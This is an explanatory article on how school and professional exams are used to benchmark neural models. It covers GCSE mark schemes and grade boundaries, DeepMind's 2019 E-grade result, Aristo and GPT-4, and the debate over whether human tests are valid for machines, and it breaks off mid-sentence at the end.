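# School examinations as a benchmark for neural models, and what a model's grade means

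## How a school exam turns answers into a grade

School examinations are a common test for neural models, which are computer programs that learn from examples rather than hand-written rules. A researcher or journalist gives a model the questions from a published exam paper, marks the answers and reports the result as a grade, a percentile or a university place. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, tested a small network on 40 maths questions from British papers for 16-year-olds. It got 14 right, which the researchers reported as an E. A much later model answered every question tested from South Korea's university entrance exam.

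A model's E is a grade equivalent, meaning the grade that a student with the same score would receive. Interpreting it requires knowing how students are graded. Examiners mark the answers, and other people later turn those marks into grades, using other evidence as well.

The GCSE (General Certificate of Secondary Education) is the exam that students in England take at about 16, subject by subject. Several exam boards write and mark the papers, including AQA and Pearson, whose brand name is Edexcel. A government regulator, Ofqual, oversees the boards. In maths, a Pearson candidate sits three papers worth a total of 240 marks.

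### From an answer to a mark

Examiners mark each item (a question or part of a question with its own marks) against a mark scheme, the board's published rules for what each answer or step earns. Maths schemes sort marks by type. Method marks (M) reward a valid step, and process marks (P) do the same in longer problems. Accuracy marks (A) reward the correct result of such a step. B marks reward a correct answer whatever the method, and C marks reward a correct explanation or conclusion. A method need not be complete to count. AQA's *Mark scheme* (2024) requires that it "could lead to a correct answer".

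Item 10(b) in Pearson's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025), for a Foundation (easier) paper that students took without calculators, is an example. It carried two marks and, judging by the answers that examiners accepted, asked for an estimate of 5.9 × 98.1. A student who multiplied 6 by 100 and wrote 600 earned both marks, one for using a rounded figure and one for the estimate. A student who rounded only the second number, to 98, and wrote 578.2 earned only the first mark. A student who multiplied the unrounded figures and then rounded the result to 600 earned nothing. The one-mark answer was much closer to the exact product, 578.79, than the two-mark answer was, but it earned less because the item tested estimation.

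Other items on the same paper gave marks to students whose final answer was wrong. Item 15, a multiplication with the answer 64.80, carried three marks, one each for a complete method, the digits 648, and the correct placing of the decimal point. The third was a "follow-through" mark, so a student who made an arithmetic slip but placed the point correctly in the resulting wrong number could still earn it, for a total of two marks out of three. In item 11(a), a subtraction of fractions with the answer 3/8, a student who reached 6/16 and then cancelled it wrongly kept full marks.

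The rules can also lower a student's mark. A correct answer normally earns full marks without any working, but on items 22(a) and 24, together worth nine marks, it earned nothing unless the student showed supporting work. If a student offers two methods and no final answer, the examiner marks both and awards the lower score. Marks for an incomplete or partly wrong answer are called partial credit, and researchers disagree about whether a model should get any.

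### Raw totals, tiers and grades

The marks an examiner gives are called raw marks, and their sum over the three papers is the raw total. The total doesn't show which questions earned the marks. Pearson's *GCSE Mathematics (1MA1) Themed papers* (2020) includes average marks on individual items, broken down by students' final grade. On a two-mark item from November 2019, factorising 9x² + 6x, students with the top grade averaged 2.00 and students with a grade 3 averaged 0.93. On a harder one-mark factorisation from the same month, students with the top grade averaged 0.44 and students two grades lower averaged 0.08. Students with a high grade are therefore likely to answer most items correctly, but have a fairly poor chance on some.

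Grade boundaries convert the raw total into a grade. Each boundary is the lowest mark that earns a given grade on a given set of papers, and the boundaries depend on the tier. Maths candidates enter either the Foundation tier, graded 1 to 5, or the harder Higher tier, graded 3 to 9, where 9 is the best grade. A total below the lowest boundary is a U, for ungraded. In AQA's *Results snapshot 2025* (2025), Foundation accounts for 61.6% of that board's maths entries.

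The table gives the lowest raw mark out of 240 for each grade in Pearson's maths GCSE. The June 2026 figures come from Pearson's *Grade Boundaries* (2026), the June 2025 figures from Edexcel (2025), and the November 2018 figures from an earlier Pearson list.

| Tier and sitting | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, June 2026 | 208 | 177 | 146 | 114 | 82 | 50 | 34 | – | – |
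| Higher, June 2025 | 217 | 186 | 156 | 121 | 87 | 53 | 36 | – | – |
| Higher, November 2018 | 194 | 159 | 125 | 95 | 66 | 37 | 22 | – | – |
| Foundation, June 2026 | – | – | – | – | 181 | 151 | 110 | 69 | 29 |
| Foundation, June 2025 | – | – | – | – | 175 | 144 | 105 | 67 | 29 |

In June 2026, 100 marks earned a grade 5 on the Higher tier and a grade 2 on Foundation. Even full marks on Foundation would have earned only a 5, the tier's highest grade. The grade for a given mark also changes from year to year, and it can rise on one tier while falling on the other. On Higher, 150 marks earned a 6 in 2025 and a 7 in 2026, while on Foundation the same mark earned a 4 in 2025 and a 3 in 2026. A score of 62.5% in GCSE maths therefore corresponded to four different grades across the two tiers and two summers.

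DeepMind's E belongs to an older scale, which ran from A* down to G. The 9 to 1 scale replaced it in maths in 2017. The two scales match only at certain points. The tutoring company Tutorful equates 7 with A and 4 with C, and places 9 above the old A*. An E, two grades below C, has no exact equivalent on the new scale. Maths exams graded by letter also had tiers. In Pearson's *Grade Boundaries* (2013), the Foundation tier led to grades C to G, and the Higher tier to grades A* to D, with a narrow band of E below D. A student could therefore get an E on either tier, with quite different raw totals.

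### Why some exams used uniform marks

Until the mid-2010s many GCSEs were modular, meaning that students took the units of a course at different sittings and their results were added up. Others were linear, with all the papers in one sitting. In 2013 Pearson offered maths in both forms.

Adding raw marks works for a linear exam, since everyone on the same tier has taken the same papers. It doesn't work for a modular exam, because students may have taken versions of a unit that differ in difficulty. AQA's *Guide to the Uniform mark scale (UMS)* gives the example of a unit on which 45 marks in summer 2016 represent the same achievement as 48 in summer 2017. If raw marks were added, a student who took the harder version would get three fewer marks for the same achievement. Grading each unit and adding up points for the grades would give a student who just reached a B the same credit as one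 who just missed an A.

They chose to convert each raw mark to a uniform mark, on a scale where the grade boundaries never move. For GCSEs, an A* always began at 90% of the maximum uniform mark, an A at 80%, and so on in steps of ten down to G at 20%. Committees set the raw boundaries afresh for each sitting, and marks between two boundaries converted in proportion:

uniform mark = lower uniform boundary + (raw mark − lower raw boundary) ÷ (width of the grade in raw marks) × (width of the grade in uniform marks)

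In one of AQA's worked examples, a Higher unit has a maximum of 60 raw marks and 90 uniform marks. Grade C starts at 34 raw marks, which convert to 54 uniform marks, and grade B starts at 40, which convert to 63. A student with 36 raw marks is a third of the way from C to B and so receives 54 + 2/6 × 9 = 57 uniform marks. Raw marks of 58, 59 and 60 all convert to the maximum of 90.

The fixed percentages apply to uniform marks, so the share of raw marks a student needed could be different. In AQA's specimen Foundation unit, an E required 33 of 60 raw marks, or 55%, although the uniform boundary for an E was 40%. From 2014 all GCSEs were linear. The older courses kept uniform marks until the boards withdrew them, and the reformed courses use only raw marks.

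### Who sets the boundaries, and when

Exam boards set the grade boundaries when marking is nearly complete. According to the government guidance *GCSE and A level grading* (2025), they cannot do it sooner because nobody can tell how hard students will find a paper until they have sat it. If the paper turns out easier than last year's, the boundaries go up.

According to Ofqual (2015), a committee first predicts what share of the year group should reach a key grade, using the group's results in national tests at the end of primary school and the past relationship between those tests and GCSEs. If it predicts 70%, the natural starting point for the grade boundary is the mark that 70% of students reached. Senior examiners then read scripts near that mark (Schools Week mentions two marks either way) and compare them with scripts from the same boundary a year earlier.

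The two kinds of evidence do not carry quite the same weight. Under the rules for 2026, if a board judges that students' work is not comparable with the previous year's, Ofqual (2026) expects it to provide "compelling evidence", particularly where the technical data give that judgement little support. Ofqual can also step in over very small differences. In 2016 it required Pearson to move the grade C boundary on one Higher maths paper from 32 to 33, to keep it in line with the other boards and with past years.

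Setting grade boundaries using predictions from students' earlier results can hide real improvement. Suppose this year's students have learned more maths than earlier students with the same primary school results. They score higher, the paper looks easier than it was, and the boundaries rise to cancel the gain. Examiners reading scripts may notice, but a slow improvement of a percentage point or so is hard to see.

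The National Reference Test is meant to detect such changes. Each February and March, a sample of students about to take their GCSEs sits a short test in English or maths. The sample was over 13,500 in 2026. The test stays equally hard from year to year, so a change in scores points to a change in the students. In maths, Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) puts the share of students expected to reach grade 7 or above at 19.9% in 2017 and 23.9% in 2026, each with a margin of about 1.3 percentage points either way. There was no significant change at grade 4.

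In August 2026 Ofqual told the boards to take the test into account for grades 5 to 9, so that boundaries were, in the words of its report *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026), "lower than they otherwise would have been". Boundaries could still be higher than in 2025, and Pearson's Foundation boundary for a 5 rose by six marks. The published figures do not show how much of the fall on Higher came from the adjustment and how much from any difference in the difficulty of the papers. *GCSE results day 2026* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that this was the first time the test had directly influenced grades, and that the share of maths results at grade 7 or above rose from 21.5% to 22.3%.

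Grade boundaries depend partly on a policy decision about how much evidence Ofqual needs before it adjusts them. Results usually dip when a new exam is introduced and recover as teachers get used to it. Since 2017 was the first year of the new GCSE, the improvement since then may partly reflect this recovery. Ofqual attributed a significant rise in 2019 to this effect and did not adjust grades. Measured from 2019, the gain at grade 7 is only 1.3 points. Results in 2024 and 2025 were again significantly above those of 2017, but Ofqual wanted a longer trend. It also checked whether students had tried harder, but they reported less effort than in 2017. English results fell by a similar amount, from 69.9% to 66.1% at grade 4, and Ofqual made no adjustment because it did not yet consider the decline a sustained trend.

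### Grades tied to a standard and grades tied to rank

The GCSE uses statistics, but it aims to grade students against a standard. It doesn't limit how many students can get each grade, so if everyone's work improved, everyone's grade could in principle rise. South Korea's university entrance exam, the College Scholastic Ability Test, grades mathematics by rank, so if every candidate improved equally, no grade would change. Roughly the top 4% of candidates receive grade 1, the next 7% grade 2, and so on down to grade 9.

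Anyone can compare a model's score with the mark set as a GCSE grade boundary, provided that the score comes from the same papers and the same marking. A Korean grade in mathematics depends on how a candidate performed relative to the others who took the exam. In both cases, the group whose results determined the boundary does not include the model.

### How a model sits a paper

Testers first turn the printed paper into input, either by uploading the pages as images or by transcribing the questions and retyping equations in a notation the model can read. They then decide whether to keep the figures, describe them in words, or drop the questions that need them. On Pearson's 2025 Foundation paper, students could earn five marks in total for completing a bar chart, completing a kite and drawing a curve, and another four for a proof about angles in a diagram. Pearson publishes grade boundaries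 for the full 240 marks across three papers, so a tester who drops such questions or uses only one paper is scoring the model out of a smaller total than the one the boundaries apply to.

The prompt is the text that accompanies each question. It may include solved examples, and it may instruct the model either to show its working or to give only the answer. A model that follows an instruction to give only the answer would lose the nine marks on items 22(a) and 24, however good its maths.

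Finally, a person or a program marks the output. A person can apply the full mark scheme. Programs often use exact-match scoring, which gives 1 if the output matches a stored answer character for character and 0 otherwise. If the stored answer to the estimation item were 600, such a program would give the same credit to the student who earned two marks and the student who earned none. It would reject 578.2, which earned one mark, and 588 and 590, which examiners accepted for full marks.

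## The 2019 test of a neural network on British maths papers

DeepMind's E grade comes from a short passage near the end of *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*. In that paper, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network that learns only from questions and answers picks up rules it can apply to new problems. They took their phrase for this ability, "algebraically generalize", from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They generated millions of school-level maths questions to compare several kinds of network, and used the exam papers as an outside check.

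The paper's first example asks for g(h(f(x))), where f(x) = 2x + 3, h(x) = −5x − 8 and g(x) = 7x − 4. A person starts from the inside, works out that h(f(x)) is −10x − 23, remembers that result and applies g to get −70x − 165. The researchers reasoned that a network would struggle to do well on a wide range of such problems unless it had at least some of the abilities a person uses here, such as planning the order of the steps and storing intermediate results.

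### The generated questions

Saxton and colleagues wrote programs to generate the questions rather than asking large numbers of people to write them, which gave them many more questions and precise control over difficulty. They started from a national school curriculum up to age 16, left out geometry because they wanted text-only questions, and added topics to test algebraic reasoning. The questions range from rounding and clock times to probability and differentiation.

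The dataset consists of modules, each generating one type of question. The paper's appendix describes 39 of them. Many modules can be chained, so a question might ask which of two numbers is bigger when one of them is the solution of an equation.

For most modules, the program picked the answer first and worked backwards to a question, because random questions are often useless. For example, a long product is zero whenever one of its factors is zero, and a random pair of simultaneous equations rarely has whole-number solutions.

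Each module produced 2 million training questions and 100,000 test questions. Each time it generated a question, the program had at most a one in 100 million chance of producing any particular test question, so at most 2% of the test questions would also have appeared in training. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, distributes a version with 10,000 test questions per module.

One sample question gives the equations −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372 and asks for r. The stored answer is 4. Questions are at most 160 characters long and answers at most 30, and the wording varies little.

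The researchers tested the networks on new questions of the same types as the training questions (interpolation) and on questions that went beyond them in some respect, such as having larger numbers or more terms to add (extrapolation). Both tests used exact-match scoring, which the researchers considered appropriate because the answers took such a restricted form. They averaged the scores within each module and then across modules, so rounding counted as much as simultaneous equations.

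### The network

The network later tested on the exam was a Transformer, a design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017 and that gave the best results in machine translation at the time. Its encoder turns the question into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each character, and repeatedly updates each vector using the others. Its decoder then produces the answer one character at a time, always choosing the most probable one. Translation systems typically work with whole words, but Saxton and colleagues used single characters so that the network could process any mathematical expression.

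This Transformer had 30 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training ran for 500,000 batches of 1,024 questions, or about 512 million questions counting repeats. The network learned to output only the final answer.

The researchers tested only general-purpose designs. They excluded systems with built-in mathematical operations, although they had no doubt that some of these would do well on the same tasks. The study therefore measured how much maths a general-purpose network could learn from examples, which is a narrower question than how well a computer could do maths in 2019.

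### Accuracy and failures

The Transformer averaged 76% correct on the interpolation tests and 50% on the extrapolation tests. The other five networks, all recurrent networks, an older type, reached at most 58% and 43%. The two averages cover different topics, because only 15 modules had an extrapolation version and only one of those, on the roots of larger polynomials, was in algebra.

Accuracy also varied widely between modules. All the networks were nearly perfect at rounding and at finding a digit's place value, and they did fairly well at comparing numbers. Prime numbers were among the hardest topics. Asked for the prime factors of 235,232,673, the Transformer gave 3, 11, 13, 19, 23 and 1487 instead of the correct 3, 13, 19 and 317,453.

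The Transformer got at least 90% of arithmetic questions right when they involved only adding and subtracting several numbers, or only multiplying and dividing them. When a question mixed all four operations and used brackets, accuracy fell to about 50%. The answers were of similar size in all three modules, so larger numbers can't explain the drop. The researchers suggested that a network can handle a plain sum more or less in parallel, but has to calculate intermediate values first when an expression has brackets. They concluded that the networks were "learning relatively shallow tricks" on many of the modules.

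They had also tried a network with a separate memory, which could in theory store such values. After a day of training it had reached only 10% accuracy, a level most of the other networks passed in under an hour. O'Neill (2019) sought outside opinions on the work for *Mathematical Reasoning Challenges Artificial Intelligence*, a news feature in the journal *Engineering*. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh said that examples of questions and answers alone did not seem to be enough for a network to infer the rules for combining operations.

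Several news reports covered the networks' failure to add up a row of ones. Both the Transformer and a recurrent network were right for up to six ones, answered 6 for seven ones, and gave other wrong answers for longer rows. Yet the networks could correctly work out −34 + 53 − 936 − 297 + 162 − 242 − 128, which also has seven terms and much larger numbers. Anyone who can do that sum by the usual method can add seven ones. Saxton and colleagues had no good explanation, but guessed that the networks added the numbers in groups and used differences between the numbers to keep track of the groups, which would fail when all the numbers were the same.

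A small change in punctuation could also cause a failure. One trained Transformer correctly answered 68 to "Calculate 17 * 4." but answered 69 when the researchers removed the full stop. They had not trained the networks on varied wording and did not expect them to cope with it, but questions on real exam papers can differ from the generated ones much more than this.

### The forty exam questions

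The researchers selected 40 questions from four Higher tier papers that Edexcel set in 2012 and 2013, leaving out any that involved a graph, table or other figure. They gave the questions only to the Transformer, which had been trained entirely on generated questions.

The network answered 14 of 40 questions correctly, or 35%. The researchers reported this as proportionally equivalent to an E, citing a Pearson list of uniform mark boundaries. Whether an E was the right grade depends on how they converted the score.

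The paper gives two of the 14 correct answers as examples. The network solved the simultaneous equations 5x + 2y = 11 and 4x − 3y = 18, and it gave 33 as the next number in the sequence 3, 9, 15, 21, 27. The researchers also quote a plausible but wrong factorisation, for which they gave no credit.

An appendix reproduces all 40 questions, and every one of them is algebra. They fall into these groups:

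| Task | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify an expression | 9 | m⁵ ÷ m³ |
| Factorise | 8 | x² + 7x |
| Expand brackets | 8 | (x + 4)(x + 6) |
| Solve an equation or inequality | 8 | 7(x + 2) = 7 |
| Rearrange a formula | 3 | make h the subject of t = gh/10 |
| Find a value from a formula | 2 | A = 4bc, A = 100, b = 2, find c |
| Continue a sequence | 2 | 3, 10, 17, 24 |

Leaving out questions with figures would have removed most of the geometry and statistics. It doesn't explain why none of the 40 questions covers percentages or ratio, or why none describes a situation in words and leaves the candidate to work out which calculation to do. There are also no questions on rounding, place value or comparing numbers, which were the network's best topics. The score of 14 out of 40 therefore covers only exam algebra, and the network might have done better or worse on the rest of the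 papers.

Some questions ask for less than a student would normally have to give. A GCSE question on simultaneous equations usually asks for both unknowns, but the two in the appendix ask only for x. In the one the network is known to have solved, x is 3 and y is −2, so the full answer was the single character 3. The generated questions on simultaneous equations have the same shortened form, asking for one named letter.

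No training module covered rearranging formulas, inequalities, or simplifying fractions that contain letters, which account for seven of the 40 questions. These gaps can explain only part of the result, because even if all 14 correct answers came from the other 33 questions, the network got 19 of those wrong. Some of the 33 may also have differed from anything in training. For instance, the solutions of 3x² − 4x − 2 = 0 involve the square root of 10. But expanding brackets, factorising quadratics and simplifying powers all had their own modules, and together they make up about half of the exam questions.

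### What the researchers concluded

Early in the paper, Saxton and colleagues write that it is "not plausible" that models trained on the dataset would do well on real exams, because the wording of the generated questions and answers varies too little. They expected the dataset to have a more limited use, checking particular skills while other people developed models that could attempt real exams.

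Despite the E grade, the researchers think a general-purpose network might be able to learn enough to do very well on unseen exams if the people generating its training data knew the syllabus and the network could take in diagrams. They add that such a network would probably make different errors from school students and generalise differently.

The two statements are compatible, because the first is about networks trained on this dataset and the second is about a network with better training data and the ability to read figures. But the second leaves out the problem of wording, which was the reason for the first. The 40 exam questions contained hardly any words beyond instructions such as "expand" and "solve", so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown whether the network could read an ordinary exam question. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's closing section that the dataset does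 not address complex language, and that much of the difficulty of a word problem lies in turning the description into algebra.

Their optimism is also slightly at odds with their other findings. The networks failed completely when they had to add more numbers than in any training question, and the researchers suspected that the networks relied on shallow tricks. A network using such tricks could perhaps still do well on an exam if its training questions were close enough to the exam questions. The paper reports no experiment with a training set based on the syllabus, so the forecast remains a judgement about what might work.

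### "Flunks"

Saxton and colleagues put the paper online in early April 2019 and presented it that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Journalists concentrated on the exam. Synced's *DeepMind AI Flunks High School Math Test* (2019), published on 5 April, reported that all the models scored around 35% on the 40 questions, although only the Transformer had taken the exam. It also described the main designs as roughly equal overall, but the Transformer averaged 18 percentage points more than the next best network on the interpolation tests.

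The story changed further as other outlets picked it up. Robitzki, in *Google's Best AI Just Flunked a High School Math Test*, relied partly on Synced's article and gave the score of 14 out of 40 but not the E grade. NDTV mistook "DeepMind" for the name of a program and reported that it had failed a maths test for 16-year-olds. The researchers had trained a fairly small network for this study and had chosen its design because it had no maths built in, but both articles presented it as Google's best AI.

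Tiernan Ray's article for ZDNet, *AI ain't no A student*, did include the E grade, under a headline saying that DeepMind "nearly" flunked. Ray wrote that AI was having a hard time learning any basic maths. Science Times (2019) printed almost the same sentence but attributed the judgement to the researchers, whose paper contains nothing so sweeping. They describe the networks' performance on the dataset as moderate and report nearly perfect scores on some basic topics.

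Whether an E counts as failing is partly a matter of convention, since it was the lowest grade available on the Higher tier but still a grade. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, told O'Neill that the "flunks" verdict was perhaps a little unfair, though the result did not surprise him. David Saxton, the paper's first author, was most surprised by how well an off-the-shelf language model had done on many types of maths question.

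Five years later, DeepMind reported results on much harder school-level maths. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) described how two DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. This was a silver-medal score. Pushmeet Kohli, who co-wrote the 2019 paper and was by then a vice president of research at DeepMind, told Axios that no AI system had previously had a high success rate on such problems. In 2025, systems from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called the results impressive but found it hard to judge how much they mattered because neither company had given much detail about how its system worked.

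## Three views of what an exam grade says about a model

Researchers were arguing about using school exams to test machines well before DeepMind reported its model's E grade. Some consider exams a good yardstick because people outside AI write them and students already take them. Others think a grade loses its meaning when a model earns it, since exams rely on assumptions about human candidates that may not be true of models. A third group, drawing on educational measurement, would keep the questions but replace the grade with a better-calibrated measure.

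### Exams as an outside yardstick

In *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (2016), Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle proposed school exams as a better test than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They wanted a test that was clearly measurable, ran from easy to hard, was ambitious but realistic, and would motivate researchers. They argued that school exams meet these criteria and also require some understanding of language and the world. In their view, it also helps that exams are familiar to the public and make it easy to compare a program's performance with people's.

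Clark and Etzioni preferred exams to tests designed for machines because exams offer "a natural sample of problems". Researchers who write their own common-sense questions are likely to write ones that fit their own idea of common sense. Clark and Etzioni also required a program to take the exam exactly as written, so that nobody could make the task easier by rewording it.

Clark and Etzioni took seriously the objection that a program might pass without understanding anything, by searching the web or counting which words often occur together. In their experience, these methods worked for some questions but not for many others. One question has fourth graders (children of nine or ten) planning a roller-skate race and asks which surface would be best: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass. Word counts are misleading here because "sand" often occurs near "surface", and "gravel" near "graders", which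 are also machines that smooth roads. In arithmetic, the word "lost" can go with either addition or subtraction. A team that won five games and lost three played eight, while a boy who had eight balloons and lost two has six. Because the questions vary so much, Clark and Etzioni thought a single shortcut was unlikely to answer them all.

They answered "Not necessarily" to the question of whether passing would prove a computer intelligent, but they thought it would show several skills that people associate with intelligence.

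### Aristo and the New York science exams

The institute had its own program, Aristo, intended for the New York Regents science exams, which students take in grades 4, 8 and 12, at the end of elementary, middle and high school. MIT Technology Review (2015) described how Aristo could work out when a rabbit's fur is thickest. It combined a study guide's statement that bears grow thicker pelts in winter with the fact that rabbits, like bears, are mammals.

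In 2016 Aristo averaged 75% on the Grade 4 questions it attempted, 63% on Grade 8 and 41% on Grade 12. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported 91.6% on Grade 8, or 109 of 119 test questions, and more than 83% on Grade 12. By then Aristo consisted of eight programs that each chose an answer. Some searched a collection of texts for a sentence stating the answer, and others reasoned over stored facts. Most of the improvement came from two programs that used BERT and RoBERTa, language models trained on large amounts of text.

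These scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. The table shows roughly how the questions on each exam divide, by Clark and colleagues' count.

| Exam | Multiple choice, no diagram (tested) | Multiple choice with diagram | Written answer, no diagram | Written answer with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 | 45% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Grade 8 | 25% | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| Grade 12 | 40% | 25% | 15% | 20% |

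The Grade 8 result comes from about a quarter of the exam's questions. A student who did equally well on that quarter and left the rest blank would have answered about 23% of the exam's questions correctly. The researchers left out questions with diagrams because they were studying language and reasoning. They left out questions with written answers because most of those also use a diagram and many require an explanation. But in 2016 Clark and Etzioni had counted diagrams as part of the challenge, calling spatial reasoning a "fundamental aspect of intelligence".

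The A in the paper's title is a grade equivalent, like DeepMind's E. New York's overall score combines the exam with lab work, and a score above 85% meets the state's standards "with distinction". Clark and colleagues wrote that Aristo would have reached this level if the same rule applied to the questions it took. They called this a somewhat loose comparison and added that science as a whole requires much more.

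The Aristo researchers also checked whether the score depended on quirks in the questions. On the Grade 8 exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began, Aristo averaged 93.3%. A version that saw only the answer options got 38% right across all the test sets, where guessing would give 25%, so hidden clues in the options can explain only a small part of the result. When the researchers added four wrong options chosen to fool the program and retrained it, scores fell by about 10%.

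### GPT-4's exam table

OpenAI applied the same practice to a much wider range of exams when it launched its language model GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a 34-row table covering the American bar exam, university admission tests, 15 Advanced Placement (AP) exams for high school students, programming problems and wine theory for sommeliers.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams from publicly available materials, without training it specifically for them. It wrote separate prompts for multiple-choice and written questions and included images where a question needed them. It then combined the marks by each exam's published method and estimated the percentile, the share of human candidates who scored lower. Some questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also calculated each score without them and reported the lower of the two.

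A few of the results, for the version of GPT-4 that could read images, were:

| Exam | Score | Estimated percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 out of 400 | about 90th |
| SAT Math (university admission) | 700 out of 800 | about 89th |
| AP Biology | 5 out of 5 | 85th to 100th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 out of 5 | 43rd to 59th |
| AP English Literature | 2 out of 5 | 8th to 22nd |
| AMC 12 (maths contest) | 60 out of 150 | 45th to 66th |
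| AMC 10 (maths contest for younger students) | 30 out of 150 | 6th to 12th |

Such a table is appealing because anyone who has been to an American high school can see that GPT-4 was strong in biology and weak in literature, without knowing how researchers test models. It also helps that no AI company wrote these exams and that many people have taken them.

But the results also look odd as a description of a candidate. GPT-4 got twice as many points on the contest for older students as on the one for younger students. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on most of the exams, and in the same report that it was less capable than humans in many real-world situations. For a person, a place in the top tenth of bar candidates would normally say something about both. (The bar exam percentile was itself open to dispute, and *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* later took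 it up.)

### Tests that assume a human candidate

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected to using school exams as benchmarks at all, before Aristo had much success. Davis (2014), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, argues that examiners have no reason to ask something every candidate will get right, so exams leave out what "any fool knows". No examiner would ask whether a watermelon will fit into a sandwich bag if you fold it. A student who has mastered the hard parts of a subject almost certainly knows such things too, but a program may not, because what is hard for people can be easy for a computer, and vice versa.

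Davis found that only eight of the 75 questions in a sample SAT physics test drew on knowledge of the everyday world, most of them slightly. Only one drew on it in any depth, asking what can be inferred about an airplane's motion from a ring hanging on a chain. He also found questions that rewarded the wrong thing, such as a Grade 4 Regents question from 2014. It gave the noon temperature on four successive Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51, and asked students to predict the fifth, with 54 as the expected answer. It is much easier to write a program that continues the sequence than one that recognises that weather doesn't work like this.

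Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test common sense indirectly. In one Regents question, a student reaches into a bag of smooth objects without looking. A candidate has to know what touch and sight can each detect to work out that the student can identify the objects' shape but not their colour. Davis had considered this argument, and judged from the tests he examined that a program could pass with very little basic knowledge.

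Some of Aristo's later results support him. Clark and colleagues gave it short stories and asked how many objects a character was holding. In one, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk. Aristo was right 6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but it scored 94% on questions that depended on the word "not". Its high exam score did not guarantee a skill that any eighth grader has, though it could learn to answer the counting questions almost perfectly if the researchers trained it on them.

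Neither side foresaw how a program would eventually pass the exams. Davis expected this to require major advances in representing knowledge and interpreting diagrams. Clark and Etzioni also expected the exams to force progress on such problems, but allowed that existing data-driven methods might be enough, which they said would be "a startling result". Aristo improved mainly through general-purpose language models, and it never had to interpret the diagrams. Its score alone doesn't show whether the models picked up more knowledge from text than anyone had expected or the questions required less knowledge than they seemed to.

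Davis also doubted most of the supposed advantages of exams. He accepted that researchers who write their own tests may favour their own methods, but expected this to do less damage than using tests made for people. He saw little value in knowing how well humans of different ages do on a question, since "there is no such thing as the mental age of an AI program". The one serious advantage he saw was that the public understands exams, but he thought this could also mislead people. When researchers published a paper on an AI system with the verbal IQ of a four-year-old, news outlets reported that the system was as smart as a four-year-old. Reporters made the same mistake in the opposite direction when they wrote that DeepMind's AI had flunked maths. In *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (2015), Davis proposed a set of hand-made multiple-choice questions about topics such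 as time, causality and impossible situations.

GPT-4's results brought the objection to a wider audience. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded with *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They suspected that the model had memorised some of its answers, but considered this the smaller problem. Lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. The exam is useful because people who pass it tend to have other abilities too, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no reason to assume that this holds for a language model. In psychology's terms, the exam lacks construct validity for models, meaning that it doesn't measure the wider ability it is supposed to measure. They added that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models are good at. They would rather study how well professionals do their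 real work with AI tools.

This argument applies more directly to a licensing exam than to a GCSE, because nobody hires a mathematician on the basis of a GCSE grade. But schools and employers do use the grade as a sign of what a student can do outside the exam, so it also matters what other abilities a GCSE grade indicates.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction in people and machines, wrote in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023) that we assume human candidates have not already seen the questions, and that someone who answers a question correctly could answer a very similar one. We also tend to assume that a correct answer comes from understanding, but a model may have found an accidental clue in the wording. To test the second assumption, she took a question from a business school exam on which a professor had given ChatGPT an A+, and wrote a new question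 about the same concept. ChatGPT's response was incoherent.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's article tried Mitchell's question on GPT-4, which answered correctly every time. But Mitchell also reported that GPT-4 failed a variant of a physical reasoning test. Such failures are specific to the models tested at the time, and a better model may not repeat them. They are good evidence that testers should vary their questions, but weaker evidence that exams can never work for machines.

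Mitchell's more recent argument depends less on any one failure. In a 2025 NeurIPS lecture, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she told the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that the horse failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if it couldn't see the questioner's face. It had been stopping when it saw a slight change in the questioner's expression. Only a control experiment could show how the horse produced its correct answers.

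She gave a modern parallel from her own group's work on visual puzzles, in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. When three AI models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. These were puzzles rather than exam questions, and stating a rule is not the same as using it, but the difference suggests that solvers with equal scores can reach their answers in different ways.

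In *Position*, whose subtitle begins "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests", Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) turned these worries into a condition that researchers can test. They compare giving a model a human test to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. Psychologists and test designers choose questions and interpret scores using data from a particular human population. Outside that population the score may mean something else, even among people, which is why nobody would give young children the SAT.

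The condition is called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues start with a simple model of how a candidate's score on an item depends on an underlying trait:

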